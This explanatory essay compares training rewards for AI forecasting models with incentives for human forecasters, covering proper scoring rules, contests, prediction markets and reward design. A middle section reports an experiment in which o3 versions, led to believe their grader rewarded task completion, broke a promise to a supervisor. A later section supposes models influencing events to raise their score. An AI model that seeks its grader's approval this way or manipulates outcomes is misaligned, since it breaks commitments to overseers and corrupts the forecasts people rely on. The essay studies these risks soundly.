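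Training can get credit for an improvement that a much simpler method would also produce. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing training with a separate calibrator, a small program that corrects the model's probabilities, using the same data and amount of computation. In *Future-as-Label*, training lowered the Brier score on Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179. Shifting all the untrained model's forecasts in each bin by that bin's average error would lower its score by at least the square of its ECE, 0.218² = 0.047, to 0.200 or less. This simple correction could therefore have produced about 70% of the gain or more. A correction fitted on earlier questions would do slightly worse, because this calculation uses the test outcomes.

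To show that the reward, rather than training in general, caused an improvement, a study has to keep the data and algorithm fixed and change only the reward. The RLCR experiments did this by comparing a correctness reward with one that also scored confidence, and the OpenForesight team did it with its three rewards. In both cases, scoring confidence greatly improved calibration. Neither the Mantic study nor *Future-as-Label* reports scores for such a comparison. Their gains show that training on resolved questions works, but another proper scoring rule might have done as well.

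## How training rewards differ from incentives for human forecasters

Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules to get honest forecasts from people, and the same formulas apply to models. But a payment affects people because they expect it and want it. If a company announces a bonus for accurate forecasts, its forecasters can change how they work before anyone is paid. A training reward has no effect until the code computes it and uses it to update the model's weights. If a developer rewrites the reward code but doesn't train the model further, the model's forecasts normally stay the same.

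Scores can also shape human forecasters' behaviour without any planning on their part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that forecasters who happen to behave in the rewarded way rise in the rankings, and that others learn from their scores. Both processes resemble training. However, a forecasting platform offers incentives to people who already have their own goals, rather than building its forecasters from scratch.

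### Whether a model pursues its reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the way policy gradients work does not imply that a trained model wants its reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It strengthens computations about the reward itself only if they helped produce the action. Similarly, a high reward based on the Brier score might strengthen a forecasting model's tendency to check base rates without making it aim for good Brier scores.

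One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce a model that pursues reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people mainly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that reliably goes along with it, such as putting the trash away. He still expects capable agents to care about reward to some degree, as a secondary goal. He also notes that he had not analysed models that begin with language training. This gap is important because a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so its early rollouts can include reasoning about them, which training can then reinforce.

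Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that this can happen. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, the two preferences were swapped.

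Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

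The team also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more often than earlier ones when it conflicted with the preferences of users, leadership or the law. When two of the other three disagreed, the models' choices changed little over the training run. The trend toward the grader's preference was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

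These results show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. They do not show that the model values reward for its own sake, which Turner doubts, because a model might seek a grader's approval to serve some other goal. The experiments also did not include probability forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a model that pursues its score and a model that tries to be accurate would both report the true probability. Their reports would differ if the first model came to believe that its grader preferred bold forecasts.

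### Attitudes to risk

Most people prefer a safe payment to a gamble with the same average, and this changes what they report even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, receives one minus the Brier score in some currency, and values money by its square root. The forecaster chooses the report r that maximizes

0.7 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3 √(1 − r²)

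The best report is about 0.65.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.790 | 0.882 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.788 | 0.884 |

Reporting 0.65 lowers the forecaster's average payment very little and brings the two possible payments closer together. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that, for some specific utility functions, risk-averse people spread their probabilities almost evenly under the quadratic (Brier) rule, while risk-seeking people report very sharp forecasts. For example, someone whose utility is the square of the payment would report certainty in this case.

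A plain policy gradient is risk-neutral because its average update depends only on average rewards, so training favours 0.70. But a developer can introduce risk aversion by accident. If the reward were the square root of one minus the Brier score, training would favour 0.65, as the payment did.

With people, an organizer can avoid the problem by offering a fixed prize, won with a probability of one minus the Brier score, instead of paying money based on the score. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning then does best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. For a model, such a lottery would only add noise. With a report of 0.70, it would raise the standard deviation of the reward from 0.18 to 0.41 without changing its average.

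### Effort and participation

The size of a payment affects how much work people do. Suppose an hour of research would move a forecaster's belief from 50% to either 30% or 70%. This would lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. If the payment is $100 times one minus the Brier score, the hour adds $4 to the expected payment, and most people would skip it. If the multiplier is $1,000, the hour adds $40.

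People also need a reason to take part. A contract that charged forecasters $1,000 times their Brier score would create the same incentive to do research, but an honest forecaster would lose an average of $210 on an event with a 70% chance. Adding a fixed payment of $1,000 makes the contract attractive without changing the best report.

In training, a constant added to every reward cancels out when the code subtracts the group's average. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the updates larger, much like a higher learning rate. Under standard GRPO, even this effect disappears. The size of the reward matters relative to other terms, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's coefficient by ten.

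Human forecasters weigh the reward for more research against other uses of their time, but a model doesn't. If rollouts with more research score 0.04 better on average, training favours them, however small the reward's scale, unless the code subtracts a penalty for research. The developer pays for the computing time and has to decide how much research is worth its cost.

### Why a prize for the best forecast rewards exaggeration

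Forecasting contests usually give a prize or a title to whoever scores best, rather than paying each person according to their score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and you have one rival, who honestly reports 0.7. You tie if you report the same number, but if you report anything higher, you get the better Brier score whenever the event happens, so you win 70% of the time. A report of 0.71 wins as often as a report of 0.99, because the margin doesn't count.

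Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Someone who takes the reports at face value may conclude that the forecasters are overconfident, even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. A decision maker who understands the contest can correct for the exaggeration.

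A contest can also lead forecasters to study their rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results. He had built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration becomes less useful as a tournament includes more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numerical questions and 31 entrants, one of whom knew the true distribution for every question. By reporting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast for one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Once tournaments had about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

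In 10,000 simulated tournaments with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. They finished in the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly finished there least often of the four types tested, behind even unskilled forecasters, who sometimes got lucky. A forecaster who needs an exceptional result can gain from a strategy that makes their scores lower on average but more variable.

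### Prizes that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if only the reports and outcomes determine a contest's winner, honesty cannot be strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any probability between 0 and 1, so different reports must sometimes do equally well.

Their solution is to select the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

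1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is a proper one between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Suppose you report 0.9 for an event with a 70% chance against a rival who reports 0.7. You win 54% of the time if the event happens and 34% if it doesn't, or 48% on average. An honest report would have given you a 50% chance.

The disadvantage is that skill has little influence on who wins. With 100 entrants, someone whose Brier score is 0.04 better than the average of the others has a 1.04% chance instead of 1%. Sempere and Lawsen warn that when skill changes the odds this little, people may just enter the community's median forecast instead of making their own. To give skill more influence, Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version for independent events, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the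 most. As the number of questions grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that one question's result reveals nothing about the others.

### Training methods that recreate a contest

Some training methods reward a rollout for outscoring other rollouts on the same question rather than for scoring well. When GRPO normalizes the rewards in a group of two, it keeps only which rollout scored higher. This is equivalent to the two-person contest between forecasters and has the same bias toward exaggeration.

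The same thing can happen without GRPO. Suppose a developer samples several rollouts per question and fine-tunes the model to imitate the one with the best score. If the reports range from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event has a 70% chance of happening, the developer keeps the 0.9 report when it happens and the 0.5 report when it doesn't, but never an honest report of 0.7. Training on pairs of better and worse responses, as in Direct Preference Optimization, also discards the size of the difference between their scores if the developer uses a single outcome to decide which response is better.

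Subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores from a forecaster's own score leaves that forecaster's best report unchanged, so it does not create a contest. The lottery formula uses this difference, an idea that Witkowski and colleagues took from a 2004 payment scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak. The leave-one-out advantage in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* is the same difference, so it also leaves the best report unchanged.

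Witkowski and colleagues also considered dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores. This gives forecasters an incentive to shift their reports dishonestly towards the less likely outcome. Suppose each forecaster's score is one minus their Brier score, and their chance of winning is their share of the total. If your only rival reports 0.7 for an event with a 70% chance, your best report is about 0.625. Scores tend to be higher when the likely outcome occurs, so dividing by their total gives that outcome less weight, whereas GRPO's division by the spread of the scores usually gives it more.

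Developers can also create a contest when they choose among finished models. If they test dozens of versions on a few questions and release the best-scoring one, they may select a version whose exaggerated forecasts happened to come true. Using more questions reduces this risk, as it does in tournaments.

### A score that depends on when the question ends

A platform can also encourage false reports by how it averages scores over time. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, lets people update their forecasts until a question resolves. According to Sempere and Lawsen, the site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. If the event happened early, the average covered only the first few days.

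In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen by then, it won't happen at all. The question then stays open for a year and resolves NO. If the event happens, a first report of r determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the first report counts for only two weeks out of 52. The part of the expected score that depends on r is

0.1 (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

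which is lowest at r = 0.74. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 10% therefore does best by reporting 74%. To correct this, the platform can weight each day as the same share of the question's full planned length, even if the question ends early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem, and that the platform its superforecasters used had a proper rule.

This lesson applies to models that forecast the same event on several dates. If the event can happen at any time and the reward is the average score over all dates until it resolves, training will favour early forecasts that are too high. Scoring every date separately and giving each the same weight, as in AlphaBet, avoids this.

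### What trading profits reward

Prediction markets reward people with profits instead of scores, and whether this encourages honest probabilities depends on how much people can trade. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. If the trader can buy only one share, the expected profit is 10 cents, and it would still be 10 cents if the trader announced 51% or 99%, because either would lead to the same purchase. A model trained on the profit from one share per question would therefore learn which side to take, but not the probability.

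Making the number of shares proportional to the model's disagreement with the market is worse. If the model reports r, the market price is m and the true probability is p, the expected profit is proportional to (r − m)(p − m). When the price is below p, this profit keeps rising as r rises, so training would push the model to report 1.

The incentive becomes honest if buying raises the price. Suppose each additional share costs one cent more. A trader who pushes the price from 50 to 60 cents buys 10 shares at an average of about 55 cents and expects to make about 50 cents. Pushing the price to 70 cents means buying 20 shares at an average of about 60 cents, for an expected profit of about zero. The trader does best by stopping at 60 cents, the true expected value. In general, if the price rises steadily from m to r, the profit is proportional to

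(r − m) × (y − (m + r)/2) = ½ [(m − y)² − (r − y)²]

where y is the outcome. The right-hand side is half the trader's improvement on the market's Brier score. A developer can therefore use this profit as a training reward, but it has the same effect as the Brier score with the market's score subtracted.

Real traders also have limited money, pay fees, and may refuse risks that a model trained on average profit would take. They can also profit from misleading others. In July 2017, a little-known group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 to 63 cents before ending the day at 70. A political scientist thought the poll might have been an attempt to move the market, but that trolling was the more likely motive. The group denied that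 it existed to move markets. A model could learn this kind of manipulation if it were trained on live profits, but not if it were trained on past prices.

### Reputation and long waits

For many forecasters, reputation matters more than money. Good Judgment selects its superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, and the title brings prestige and career opportunities. A forecaster who wants that title has the same reason to exaggerate as one competing for a cash prize. People can also enter many tournaments and publicize only their best results. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though organizers might then have to offer more money.

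Model developers have reputations to protect, although individual rollouts do not. A company that enters several models in public tournaments and advertises the one that did best faces the same temptation as a human forecaster.

People also care less about distant results. One leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell discussed a question about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within four years. A lawsuit would bring many points soon, while a NO would probably come only years later, when the forecaster expected not to care about the score. This gives the forecaster a reason to report too high a probability. A training reward doesn't lose value with time unless the code discounts it. But a developer creates the same bias by ending the training run before the NO outcomes arrive, because only the early lawsuits will have affected the weights.

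### Sharing information and choosing questions

When a platform ranks forecasters against each other, a forecaster who shares a useful fact helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they began commenting less after realizing they were better off not sharing. Someone could also create fake accounts that make bad forecasts, which would improve everyone else's scores on those questions relative to the average.

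When rollouts run separately, an agent cannot hide information from the others. But if a developer lets several agents exchange messages and then subtracts the others' average score from each agent's own, an agent can gain by making the others' forecasts worse. The proof that subtracting a baseline is harmless no longer applies, because the agent's behaviour now affects the baseline.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding a group of human forecasters for its combined forecast, so that each member gains from sharing information. In training, giving every member of the group the same reward would cancel out, so the developer has to compare the group's score with the scores of other groups on the same question.

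Forecasters who can choose their questions may choose ones that improve their score. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to improve it should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability. On platforms that reward volume, the best strategy can be to answer every question by copying the community's forecast. Copying works because averaging forecasts improves on the mean individual score. If two people report 0.4 and 0.8, their average of 0.6 has a Brier score 0.04 better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster then in Metaculus's top 50 estimated that copying could bring a new user into the top 100 within months. In training, assigning the questions prevents selective answering, and hiding other people's forecasts prevents copying.

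### Influencing the event or its resolution

Both people and models can gain by changing an outcome instead of predicting it. A person with a large bet might help to bring the event about, or put pressure on whoever decides how the question resolves. Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. People can plan to exploit such an opportunity even if they have never gained from one before. Reinforcement alone makes such behaviour more common only after it has earned a higher reward. Training on past events, which the model cannot change, therefore offers good protection against this behaviour in a model that has only learned habits.

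The absence of a past reward for influencing outcomes offers less protection against a model that reasons about its grader. In the o3 experiments, the documents changed the model's beliefs about what earned a reward, and its behaviour changed without any new reward. A forecasting model of this kind might try to influence an outcome the first time it noticed an opportunity. Developers should therefore also check for such behaviour directly.

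### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson | Learned from | Does it apply to the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for forecasts with a proper score | People | Yes, if the update preserves differences in average reward |
| Pay with lottery tickets to offset risk aversion | People | No, the lottery only adds noise to training |
| Offer a fixed payment to attract participants | People | No, a constant added to every reward cancels out |
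| Raise the stakes to encourage research | People | Mostly no, though the scale matters relative to penalties |
| Avoid prizes for finishing first | People | Yes, when a method uses only ranks or keeps only the best rollout |
| Do not let an early resolution increase a forecast's weight | People | Yes, when a model forecasts the same event on several dates |
| Reward groups so that members share information | People | Only if agents communicate, and with other groups as the baseline |
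| Subtract the average score of the others | Both | Yes, but people may need an additional payment to take part |
| Practise on thousands of past events | Models | Only partly, since people remember many of the outcomes |
| Calculate which false reports would raise the score before using it | Models | Yes, this would reveal the flaw in the time-averaged platform score |
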